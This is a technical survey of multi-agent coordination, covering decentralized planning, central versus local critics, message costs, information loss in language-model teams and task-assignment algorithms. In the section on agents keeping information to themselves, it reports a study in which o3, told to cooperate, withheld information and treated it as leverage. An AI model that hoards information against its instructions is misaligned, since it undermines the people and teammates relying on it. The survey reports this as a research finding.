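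They gave each method an hour on one processor core and reported the best of three runs. On the tiger problem, the total rewards were:

| Steps | Central planner, one agent at a time | Central planner, all agents at once | Independent actor-critic | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | −0.78 | −1.30 |
| 20 | 30.37 | 30.37 | −25.08 | −14.61 |
| 40 | 67.09 | 67.09 | −62.23 | −50.72 |
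| 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | −184.71 | −165.42 |

In the last two columns, each agent learned separately by trial and error. Over 100 steps, these agents did little better than agents that only listen, which would score −200. The planners also knew the exact probabilities and rewards, so planning together doesn't explain the whole gap. On a test with recycling robots, the independent learners earned 31.48 over ten steps and the planners earned 31.86, so the benefit of central planning depends heavily on the task.

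### Training together

A planner that computes occupancy states needs an exact model of the world, but reinforcement learning can use a simulator instead. In centralized training for decentralized execution, the training algorithm can use anything the simulator records, while the finished agents have only their own observations and any messages they can exchange. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a design principle that covers several algorithms.

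Many of them are actor-critic methods. The *actor* is an agent's policy, and the *critic* is a function that estimates the team's future reward. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. The agents don't need the critic once training ends, so it can use information that they will never have. In *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central critic receives the agents' combined history, the target locations, every agent's position and orientation, and a record of which targets the team has completed. As Amato points out, the critic still estimates how much reward the agents will collect with their separate policies, not how much a controller with all that information could collect.

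A shared reward doesn't show which agent earned it. *LangMARL* (2026) describes this *credit assignment* problem as turning one team reward into a separate learning signal for each agent. COMA, a 2018 method, addresses this problem by comparing an agent's action with the other actions it could have taken, keeping its teammates' actions fixed.

*Value factorization* deals with credit differently. Each agent learns a score $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each of its actions given its own history, and a central function combines the scores into an estimate of the team's value:

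$$Q_{\text{team}} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

VDN adds the scores. QMIX allows other combinations, which can vary with the state, as long as raising one agent's score never lowers $Q_{\text{team}}$. Training adjusts all the scores together to fit the team's reward. Afterward, each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, and the condition on $f$ guarantees that these choices together maximize $Q_{\text{team}}$. However, an agent's ranking of its actions can't depend on what a teammate is doing at that moment. When two robots meet head-on, for example, keeping right is better than keeping left only if the other robot also keeps right. QMIX can't represent this dependence, though training may still lead both robots to keep to the same side.

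Another option is to train a central controller and have each agent learn to imitate it. *ACPO* (2026) treats this as a separate category because the controller's joint policy is learned first and the agents' separate policies are copied from it. Copying is risky when the controller acts on information that the agents won't have. In the four-step tiger problem, the controller often opens a door after one round of listening, because it can compare the sounds both agents heard. An agent that copies the controller's most common response to its own sound will open a door after hearing one sound. If both agents do that, their average reward for that step is −12.175, compared with −2 for listening again.

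### Central and local critics

In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved that a central critic doesn't automatically make training more stable or improve cooperation, although researchers had widely assumed it would. If a local critic and a central critic that receives everyone's histories are both accurate, they push the agents' policies in the same direction on average. The local critic's estimate is an average over what the teammates may have seen and done. The central critic gives a separate value for each possibility, but the agent's policy can't tell the possibilities apart, so the updates average over them anyway.

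They illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions and share the reward:

| | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 1 picks B | Agent 1 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both start by choosing at random. For agent 1, A earns −6.33 on average, B earns −7.67 and C earns 3.67. C is also the best choice for agent 2, at 1.67. Both agents therefore move toward C, even if a central critic has learned that A with A is worth 11. In 50 runs of each method, the agents ended up at C with C whichever critic they had, while a central controller always found the 11. (By the table, agent 2 could still gain by switching to B, and agent 1 could then follow to reach 7. From there, neither can get to 11 without the other.)

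The central critic also makes the updates noisier. In another example, one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent chooses at random, a local critic always values cereal at 1.5, while a central critic values it at 3 or 0 depending on the drink.

A central critic that receives the state but not the agents' histories can also be wrong on average. In the tiger problem, it must assign the same value to another round of listening, whatever the agents have already heard. For one pair of policies, Lyu and colleagues put that value at −18.175. But if both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are about to open the other door and earn nearly 20.

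These results assume accurate critics, but accurate local critics are hard to learn because teammates keep changing their behavior during training. In practice, a central critic may therefore give better estimates but noisier updates.

Much of the early evidence came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark in which each agent controls one combat unit and sees only what is within range. Lyu and colleagues found that independent learners with local critics usually did about as well on it as agents trained with a central critic that received all agents' histories. Of the critics they tried with COMA, the one that received only the state did best in most scenarios. They attributed this to the benchmark, in which distant units rarely affect what a unit should do. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of acting on partial information.

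The methods differed more on other tasks, and which one did better depended on the task. On a version of the tiger problem where opening a door ends the game, agents with a central history critic learned to skip listening and open an agreed door at once, which earns −15 on average. Agents with local critics did better. On a box-pushing task, local critics and central history critics both led the agents to settle for a nearby target worth 10. A critic that received only the state got them to the far target worth 100, possibly because its errors happened to push them away from the poorer solution. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), from the same group, had found that local critics often outperformed a central one. The 2024 paper recommends giving a central critic both the histories and the state, and using local critics when there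 is no simulator to train in.

### Language model teams

Researchers now train teams of language models this way too. Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, trained a team with roles such as planner, writer, coder and tester. During training, a central critic received the full transcript and the tool logs. After training, each agent had only the part of the work it was editing, its own notes and a running summary of the team's decisions.

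On 120 coding problems, the trained team passed 74.6% of the unit tests. A team built with AutoGen, a framework in which prompts direct the cooperation, passed 68.1%, and a single model passed 61.3%. All three used models of the same size and equal budgets. These results do not separate the effect of training from the effect of centralizing it, and Qiu and colleagues did not compare central and local critics. They did compare joint and local rewards, and that comparison is more informative. With local rewards, the writing score fell from 98.7% to 94.0%, about the level of the AutoGen team, and the number of turns rose from 8.3 to 12.1.

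Other methods differ on whether to use a critic. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes MAGRPO, which trains a team on joint rewards without a critic, and MAAC, which uses a central critic. The paper argues that MAAC's actors and critic are hard to train because they have to reconstruct the state of the task, and what the other agents know, from long text histories.

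### When the plan no longer fits

Policies that work well together may not work well with other teams' policies. In the two lights puzzle, a team that never touches its switches succeeds 75% of the time, and so does a team that always throws both. No team can do better. If someone from the second team replaces operator B in the first, exactly one switch changes every time. That is right only when both lights are on, so the success rate drops to 25%.

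Sokota separates decentralized control, where one designer specifies every agent, from ad hoc coordination, where outsiders supply some of them. Central training can still help with outsiders if the designer can sample plausible ones. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) studied teams in which training changes only some of the agents. Critics that also received the histories of the uncontrolled teammates did at least as well as critics that did not. The paper also gives conditions under which the extra histories reduce noise in the updates. The noise theorem of Lyu and colleagues suggests the opposite, but it compares updates based on the critic's raw values, while the newer result concerns updates based on how much better an action does than the critic predicted.

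A plan can also fail because the world differs from the model. In the three-step tiger problem, the best separate policies have an expected reward of 5.19 if each sound is right 85% of the time, as the planner assumed. If the true figure is 70%, the expected reward falls to about −12.7, which is worse than the −6 the agents would get by never opening a door. Agents that only follow their policies will not adjust, but a controller that stayed in touch with them might notice that their reports disagree too often and change the plan.

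Agents' shared beliefs can also diverge. Under the common information approach, every agent must do the coordinator's calculation with the same inputs. If one agent misses a message, it may work out different prescriptions from the others without knowing it. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) prepares for lost messages during training. Its warehouse robots work in groups, each with its own coordinator, and no coordinator runs the whole floor. The simulator keeps the true messages even when its simulated link loses them, so a predictor can learn from them. After training, the policies and the predictor stay fixed, so the robots can't adapt if the real network fails in ways the simulator never produced.

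## What messages cost and what they lose

A central controller can use only the information that reaches it. A warehouse dispatcher, for example, can't send robots around a fallen box until a robot reports it, and a report takes time to write, send and read. If the robot shortens the report, it may leave out a detail the dispatcher needs. Agents without a controller face the same problems when they message each other.

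### When a message is worth sending

If messages are free, agents can do no better than report everything. If messages cost something, an agent has to weigh each one. Pynadath and Tambe worked this out for an agent that knows the team has reached a shared goal and must decide whether to tell the others. The same comparison works for any message $m$ with cost $c$. The agent should send it if

$$E[R \mid \text{send } m] - E[R \mid \text{stay silent}] > c$$

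where $R$ is the team's reward from then on, leaving out the cost of the message. The left side is the value of the message, and it depends on what the receivers would do differently. Suppose the fallen box would cost robot 2 a delay of 40 seconds, and robot 3 thinks there is a one in ten chance that robot 2 is about to enter the aisle. A warning saves 4 seconds on average, so it is worth sending if it costs the team less than that. If robot 2 is parked for the night, the warning is worth nothing.

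Pynadath and Tambe used a simulated pair of helicopters to test several rules for sending messages. An escort and a slower transport fly the same route, with an enemy radar somewhere along it. The escort can destroy the radar. Until the transport knows the radar is gone, it has to fly low, at half speed. It may notice the destruction for itself, or the escort can send it a message, which carries a penalty. Telling the transport at once can save it nine steps of flying if the radar is near the start of the route, but at most five if the radar is near the end, because less of the route is left.

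They varied the cost of the message and the transport's chance of noticing the radar's destruction for itself. They then compared simple rules with one that calculates the value of the message at the moment the escort destroys the radar. The losses below are relative to that rule, on a scale where the highest message cost is 1.

| Escort's rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always report | 0.161 | 1.000 |
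| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low estimate of the cost of confusion | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium estimate | 0.083 | 0.587 |

STEAM is a teamwork program Tambe published in 1997. It multiplies the probability that a teammate doesn't know something by the cost of the resulting confusion, and sends the message if the product exceeds the message's cost. This takes almost no computation, but the program uses the same estimates wherever the transport is, so for any one setting it either always reports or never does. The full calculation must consider every possible sequence of states and observations, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the task. It took under five seconds for the helicopters, but would be impractical for most real problems.

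A search over all policies found a slightly better rule for cases where the transport would probably notice for itself. The escort waits one step and reports only if the transport is still flying slowly. The transport's speed shows whether it has noticed, so the escort can often avoid sending a message.

### Messages that distract

A message can also hurt the receiver's performance if the receiver acts on irrelevant information. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of robots in 70 simulated homes. Each robot had three questions to answer, such as whether the washing machine was on, and also knew its partner's questions. A language model judged whether each object a robot saw might help its partner. The robot mentioned the object only if the model's confidence passed a threshold set using 20 other homes.

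With this filter, the robots finished in 445 seconds on average, compared with 594 seconds for robots that explored by a fixed rule and never communicated. The two groups also explored differently, so a version without the filter is more informative about the effect of communication. Robots in that version sent more, but did only about as well as robots that explored in the same way and sent nothing. In one home, a robot reported some dolls as a possible match for a red bear cushion, and its partner went to search the wrong room. Limiting the number of objects in each message didn't help either when the robot picked them at random.

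The message rate mattered less. Zhang and colleagues varied it from one message every four seconds to four per second. More frequent messages helped early on, but the final success rates were almost identical.

### What a summary can't add

A robot that filters its messages well still leaves out information, and so do language model workers when they pass on summaries. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a standard result from information theory to argue that this loss puts teams of language models at a disadvantage.

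Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ a context that one agent could hold, and $M$ the messages that a team computes from $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since the team gets $M$ from $C$ alone, the *data processing inequality* gives

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

As with free messages, anyone who has $C$ could write $M$ and answer as a reader of $M$ would, so the lowest possible error rate is no higher with $C$ than with $M$.

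The inequality concerns an ideal reader with unlimited time to think. Suppose $C$ is a 600-digit number and $Y$ is its largest prime factor. $C$ already determines $Y$, so a message can't add any information, but a message containing $Y$ would still be extremely useful to a reader with limited time. Agents can help each other by doing computation as well as by passing on facts. So to compare teams and single agents fairly, Tran and Kiela gave both the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model writes while it reasons before answering.

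They tested four models from 2025 on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it. They tried five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and each worker passed its result to the next. Another team split the question into parts that workers handled in parallel. In the other three, several agents worked on the whole question. The agents in one took different roles, those in another debated, and those in the third answered independently before a judge chose one of their answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across all models and both sets.

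| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel parts | Roles | Debate | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, the models barely reasoned, and most of the teams did better than the single agent. From 500 tokens on, the single agent had the highest average. At 10,000 tokens, the teams whose members all worked on the whole question had almost caught up, while the two teams that split it were still about 3 to 4 points behind. This roughly fits the argument about messages, though the token limits were only caps and the single agent usually used fewer tokens than the teams.

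Some of the losses happened after a team had found the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 of the harder questions correctly as a single agent but incorrectly as a sequential team. In 23 of these cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response. The team also correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, and it typically considered about twice as many people, places and other entities.

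### When less context is better

The argument assumes that one agent could hold all of $C$ and use it well. Language models often can't, because long or messy contexts make it harder for them to find the relevant information. If a model effectively works from a degraded version of $C$, that version may be no better than a good set of messages.

Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text they gave to one model, Qwen3-30B. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team did clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens gave similar results. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent did as well as the team or better. Both systems worked from the same damaged text, so a perfect single reader would have done at least as well as the team. The team's advantage came from how real models handle misleading text.

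Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, turned this tradeoff into a formula. Suppose a worker has built up a context $C$ and sends a message $M$ to the next worker. That worker has its own instructions $X$ and has to produce a result $Y$. A good message carries little of the context overall but a lot of what the next worker needs, so they give it the score

$$L(M) = I(C;M) - \beta\, I(M;Y \mid X)$$

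where lower is better. The number $\beta$ is how much a bit of relevant information is worth compared with the burden of carrying a bit of context. A single agent that keeps everything corresponds to $M=C$, which scores $H(C) - \beta\, I(C;Y \mid X)$. Here $H(C)$ is the total amount of information in the context. The benefit of splitting the work is the difference between the two scores:

$$L(C) - L(M) = \underbrace{H(C) - I(C;M)}_{H(C \mid M)} - \beta\,\underbrace{\left[I(C;Y \mid X) - I(M;Y \mid X)\right]}_{\Delta}$$

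$H(C \mid M)$ is the amount of context that the message leaves out, and $\Delta$ is the amount of relevant information lost with it. Splitting therefore helps when

$$H(C \mid M) > \beta\Delta$$

Yu and colleagues write this as $H(M \mid m) > \beta\Delta$, where $M$ is the context and $m$ is the message. They expect $\beta$ to be higher for stronger models, which can cope with clutter and so gain less from its removal.

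The formula's result depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the context contains 10,000 independent bits, of which the next worker needs 50, and the message carries only 30 of those. The message leaves out 9,970 bits, including 20 relevant ones, so the formula favors splitting unless $\beta$ is above about 498. Yet a worker that lacks two fifths of what it needs may well fail. Yu and colleagues rank models by capability instead of measuring $\beta$, so their formula can predict the direction of change in the benefit but not its size. The formula also covers only one handoff, and a message that gives the next worker everything it needs may leave out something that a later worker needs.

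### Eighteen comparisons

They tested the formula with three models on five benchmarks, one of which they scored in two ways, giving 18 comparisons. A single agent and a team of workers followed the same list of subtasks. The single agent kept the whole context, while each worker started with only its own instructions and a message from the previous worker. The table gives the team's advantage in points out of 100, with the models listed from least to most capable.

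| Task | What the message has to carry | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Where the object is and its condition | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts) | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, commonsense checks | Very little | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (choosing a product) | Prices, features and pages visited | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
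| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Facts about the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | Exact IDs, times and email addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The team did better in 13 comparisons, including all nine where a short message was enough. It did worse in five, including all three on WorkBench, where one wrong ID can ruin a later step. As predicted, the strongest model gained less from splitting than the middle one on every task except WorkBench. The weakest model doesn't fit the pattern as well, partly because it could hardly do some of the tasks. When it worked as an ordinary single agent, under 1% of its travel plans passed on either score.

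These advantages are over a single agent that had to follow the team's list of subtasks, which can itself be a handicap. On ALFWorld, the strongest model succeeded 89.5% of the time as a team and 90.3% as an ordinary single agent with no list. The weakest model did much better as a team, at 54.5% against 36.6%. The ordinary agent is therefore the better baseline for deciding whether to build a team.

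Yu and colleagues also removed useful details from the messages. On ALFWorld, leaving out the object's location and condition lowered success by 1.5 points for the two weaker models and 5.2 for the strongest. The effect may be small because the next worker can look for the object again. In WebShop, GPT-4o-mini's success fell from 30.3% to 22.5% when the message contained only the product's name.

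### How much one agent can hold

The limit on a single agent's context also matters for a central controller, which may have to read reports from many workers. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) varied this limit in a simulator. A language model received a chart of subtasks and their dependencies, assigned the subtasks to agents, and decided how much of each result to pass on. The simulator estimated the quality of the final result from 0 to 1. When an agent's context filled up, the simulator compressed its contents and lowered the quality.

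| Context limit in tokens | Single agent | Several agents | Advantage of several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.423 | 0.725 | +0.302 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 | +0.172 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 | +0.060 |
| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 | +0.007 |

At 128,000 tokens, the single agent already did better than teams on charts of 10, 20 and 50 subtasks, but teams were still ahead on average because the test also included larger charts. The exact crossover point depends on rules that Ren and colleagues wrote into the simulator, such as how much quality a result loses when an agent compresses it. They checked the simulator against real runs of Claude Code with six models, and its scores correlated at 0.82 with the quality of the real results. Six models is a small sample, and leaving out one of them lowered the correlation to 0.42.

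Large teams had trouble passing on everything their members needed. On charts of 100 subtasks, plan quality had almost no correlation with the number of agents (−0.02) but a correlation of 0.61 with the share of necessary handoffs that the plan included. When the charts grew from 500 to 1,000 subtasks, the share that Claude Opus 4.8 included fell from 98% to 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still included all of them. A central planner can therefore lose information even when every worker would share it.

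### Deliberating with partial observations

The data processing argument also assumes that all the information starts in one place. In the warehouse, robot 3 sees the box and the dispatcher doesn't. No agent has the full context until the others send what they know, and a dispatcher that receives summaries can't learn more from them than it could from the robots' own observations. In this case, the inequality is as much an argument against a central controller as against a team.

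In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse language models perform when they have to exchange information themselves. In 120 of the 180 tasks, two agents planned a menu, and each knew only some of the ingredients in stock and the guests' preferences. Half of these menu tasks gave the preferences as numbers and half described them in words. In the other 60 tasks, a leader and two workers divided up jobs under limits on resources that each saw only in part. The agents could talk for up to six rounds. For comparison, a single agent received all the observations, perfectly merged, and decided in one round. The score is the percentage of the best possible reward, and a decision that breaks a constraint scores zero.

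With numerical menus, GPT-5.1 scored 96 when it deliberated and 97 when centralized, so having to exchange information barely lowered the score. With menus described in words, it scored 56 when it deliberated and 91 when centralized. Nearly all of that gap came from invalid menus. The deliberating agents produced a valid menu in only 36 of 60 tasks, but those 36 scored about 93 on average, slightly above the centralized result. When dividing up jobs, GPT-5.1 scored 80 when it deliberated and 92 when centralized. Almost all of its decisions there were valid, so the loss came from worse choices.

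GPT-4.1-mini was an exception on the job tasks. It scored 50 when it deliberated with partial observations and 41 when it received all the observations at once. The deliberating agents had less information, but they could question and correct a proposal, while the centralized agent had only one round. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of information and deliberation by letting agents discuss the task after giving all of them the merged observations.

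| Model, without a solver | Partial observations, discussion | Merged observations, one round | Merged observations, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Every model scored highest with both merged observations and discussion. For GPT-4.1-mini, adding discussion to merged observations raised the score by 14.5 points, while adding merged observations to discussion raised it by only 5.3. It therefore scored about 9 points higher with discussion alone than with merged observations alone. For GPT-5.1, the gains were 3.9 points from discussion and 15.3 from merging. The exception, GPT-4.1-mini, therefore shows the value of checking a decision, which a central controller could also do. Its 9-point difference could be partly chance, since each score has a standard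 error of about 5. The difference was clearer when the agents could use a solver, a program that calculates the best decision from the information it receives. GPT-4.1-mini then scored 68 with discussion alone, 45 with merged observations alone, and 96 with both.

Agents sometimes ignored good information they had received. In the job tasks with partial observations, the solver's last suggestion to GPT-5.1 would have scored 97 on average. The agents never adopted it exactly, and their own decisions scored 76.

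### Information that agents keep to themselves

All of this assumes that agents try to share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether they do when they lose nothing by sharing. Ten agents, all copies of the same language model, each started with some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. A public directory showed who had what. Agents could send any number of requests and pieces, and they kept a copy of every piece they sent. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

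A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The eight language models, all from 2025, did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, and OpenAI's o3 17%, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. Across the eight models, general capability had almost no relationship with how many tasks they completed.

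To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time.

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

With automatic replies, o3 did nearly as well as the simple program, which shows it could ask for information and finish tasks. With automatic requests, it still did badly because it didn't send what others needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, sent information readily but was poor at requesting it and completing tasks.

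The reasoning that o3 wrote before acting supports this explanation. About 39% of its entries mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one entry, o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. The evidence that o3-mini withheld information deliberately is weaker. It answered about 95% of requests when agents wrote their own, and did much worse only when the system automatically sent requests to every agent that held the information, so it may have struggled with the number of requests.

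Small changes to the setup helped some models. Adding a bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output, bringing it to about half of what the simple program achieved. Giving GPT-5-mini three explicit rules (request what you need, send what others request, submit as soon as you can) doubled its output. Neither change made much difference to the two models that already cooperated well.

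Automatic replies work much like a shared store that every agent can read, because in both cases an agent no longer has to decide whether to help each time a teammate needs something. A controller that depends on reports from its workers doesn't have this advantage. If the workers were like o3, the controller would make decisions for the whole team with much of the information missing.

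## Assigning tasks from the center

Once a central controller has its workers' reports, it has to decide who does what. In the simplest form of this *assignment problem*, each robot does one job, each job needs one robot, and the controller wants the lowest total cost. Suppose three robots would need these numbers of minutes for three jobs:

| | J1 | J2 | J3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
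| R2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| R3 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

If each robot heads for its nearest job, all three go to J1 and the other two jobs are left undone. One way to avoid this is to pick the robot and job with the shortest time, set both aside, and repeat. This rule gives J1 to R1 (2 minutes) and J3 to R3 (5), which leaves J2 for R2 (8), for a total of 15. The best assignment sends R1 to J2, R2 to J1 and R3 to J3, for a total of 11. Switching to it adds one minute to R1's time but takes five off R2's. R1 can't work this out from its own row of the table, because the five-minute saving shows up only in R2's row.

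### The Hungarian method

With three robots, a controller can simply compare all six assignments. With 20 robots there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$. Harold Kuhn's *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (1955) gave a way to find the best one without going through them all. Every assignment uses exactly one number from each row and one from each column. Subtracting the same amount from a whole row or column therefore lowers the cost of every assignment equally, and the best one stays the best. On the table above, the method takes three steps:

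1. Subtract the smallest number in each row (2, 3 and 4) from the whole row.
2. Subtract the smallest remaining number in each column (0, 1 and 1) from the whole column.
3. Look for an assignment that uses only zeros.

| | J1 | J2 | J3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| R2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| R3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

R2's only zero is at J1, so R2 must take J1, R1 must take J2, and R3 must take J3. This assignment has a cost of zero in this table, and no assignment can have a lower one, so it is the best. Its original cost is the sum of the subtracted amounts, 2 + 3 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 11.

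If the zeros don't allow a complete assignment, the method covers all of them with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible and finds the smallest uncovered number. It subtracts that number from every uncovered entry, adds it to every entry where two lines cross, and tries the assignment again.

Kuhn named the Hungarian method after Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, whose ideas he had used. According to Kuhn, a researcher discovered in 2005 that Carl Jacobi, who died in 1851, had left essentially the same algorithm in his papers. Goldberg and Kennedy (1995) give the method's running time as $O(n(m+n\log n))$, where $n$ is the total number of robots and jobs and $m$ is the number of possible robot-job pairs. If every robot can do every job, the running time grows roughly with the cube of the fleet's size, so doubling the fleet multiplies it by about eight.

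The controller can get the same result without issuing orders by adding a 2-minute penalty to J1 and letting each robot choose the job with the lowest total. R1 compares 4, 3 and 9 minutes for J1, J2 and J3, and takes J2. R2 compares 5, 8 and 9 and takes J1, and R3 compares 6, 9 and 5 and takes J3. Any penalty between 1 and 5 minutes works. The robots don't need to see each other's times, but somebody has to find a penalty in that range.

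Minimizing the robots' total working time can delay the finish. Suppose one robot needs 1 minute for task A and 5 for task B, while another needs 5 and 8. Giving A to the first robot and B to the second yields the lowest total, 9 minutes, but the second robot takes 8 minutes to finish. Swapping the tasks raises the total to 10 minutes but cuts the makespan, the time until the last robot finishes, to 5. If the goal is to finish early, the controller needs a different calculation, especially when one slow robot can hold up the rest.

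### When the center's data is out of date

Suppose R1 has found that its route to J2 would take 12 minutes, but the controller has not received this information. The controller still chooses the plan it estimates at 11 minutes, which actually takes 12 + 3 + 5 = 20. Cheapest-first never sends R1 to J2, so its plan still takes 15 minutes, which is now the best possible total. Because one of its nine time estimates is wrong, the normally better algorithm produces a plan that takes 5 minutes longer than cheapest-first's.

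A small error would not have mattered, because the central plan takes 8 minutes plus R1's true time to J2 and so beats cheapest-first as long as that time is under 7 minutes. The controller can also allow for stale data. If the trip has probability $q$ of taking 12 minutes instead of 3, the central plan averages $11+9q$ minutes, which is less than 15 when $q$ is below 4/9. If R1 reports what it saw, the controller can switch to the 15-minute plan. By the rule for sending messages, the report is worth sending if it takes less than 5 minutes of the team's time.

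Fresh local knowledge doesn't always help the local method, though. Suppose R1's route is clear, but R2's route to J2 takes 17 minutes instead of 8, and only R2 knows. Cheapest-first still assigns J1 and J3 first and leaves R2 with J2, for a total of 24 minutes. The central plan doesn't use R2's route to J2, so its total is still 11 minutes. The center's advantage depends on the quality of its data, mainly the few numbers that determine which plan is best.

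One remedy is to have the robots estimate the costs and the center only assign the tasks. *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) describes a system in which each agent estimates its own cost for a set of tasks, and a central program picks the best combination that doesn't give any task to two agents. The agents don't have to share the models behind their estimates. A center like this would receive R1's figure of 12 and find the 15-minute plan. But realistic estimates can take a lot of planning, and constantly recalculating them would slow the team's reactions.

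### Bidding for jobs

An older method also distributes the matching of tasks to agents. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) had the agent holding a task announce it to the others. Those able to do the task send bids, and the announcer awards it to the best bidder. Any agent can announce one task and bid on another, so the team has no permanent center. Smith demonstrated the protocol on a distributed sensing problem.

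With the cost table, the result depends on the order of the announcements. If J1 comes first, R1 wins it with a bid of 2, and the total is 15. If J2 comes first, R1 wins it with a bid of 3, R2 then wins J1, and the total is 11. The announcer of J1 cannot know that it should wait. When the route is blocked, however, R1 bids 12 for J2, and either order leads to the 15-minute plan. Each bid is a new estimate from the robot that would do the work, so the method handles stale data well, though it can miss the best match.

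Bidders who share a goal have no reason to lie about their costs. For self-interested agents, de Weerdt and Clement describe the Vickrey auction, in which each agent makes one sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest price. Each agent's best strategy is to bid what the task is worth to it.

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes an auction without an announcer. Every robot keeps its own list of the best bid it has heard for each job and who made it. In the version for one job per robot, a robot claims the best job for which it can beat the bid on its list, then exchanges lists with its neighbors. If each robot bids 10 minus its time in minutes, all three robots first claim J1, with bids of 8, 7 and 6. After the exchange, R2 and R3 see that R1 has outbid them, so R2 claims J2 and R3 claims J3. The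 robots have reached the shortest-time-first assignment, with its total of 15, without a center.

### Bundles of jobs

Choi and colleagues' second method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, lets each robot line up several jobs:

1. A robot works out how much each job would add to its total score if it put the job at the best point in its route. From the jobs for which it can beat the highest bid it knows of, it adds the one with the largest gain to its bundle. It repeats this until the bundle is full.
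2. It sends its neighbors its list of winning bids and winners, with a record of how recent its information is.
3. If it learns that another robot has outbid it for a job, it drops that job and every job it added afterward. It had calculated the later bids on the assumption that it would be doing the earlier job.
4. The robots repeat these steps until nobody's list changes.

In a fixed, connected network, the number of rounds is at most the number of jobs the robots take on times the largest number of links a message has to cross between two robots. The robots compare only bids, so they don't have to agree about the state of the floor.

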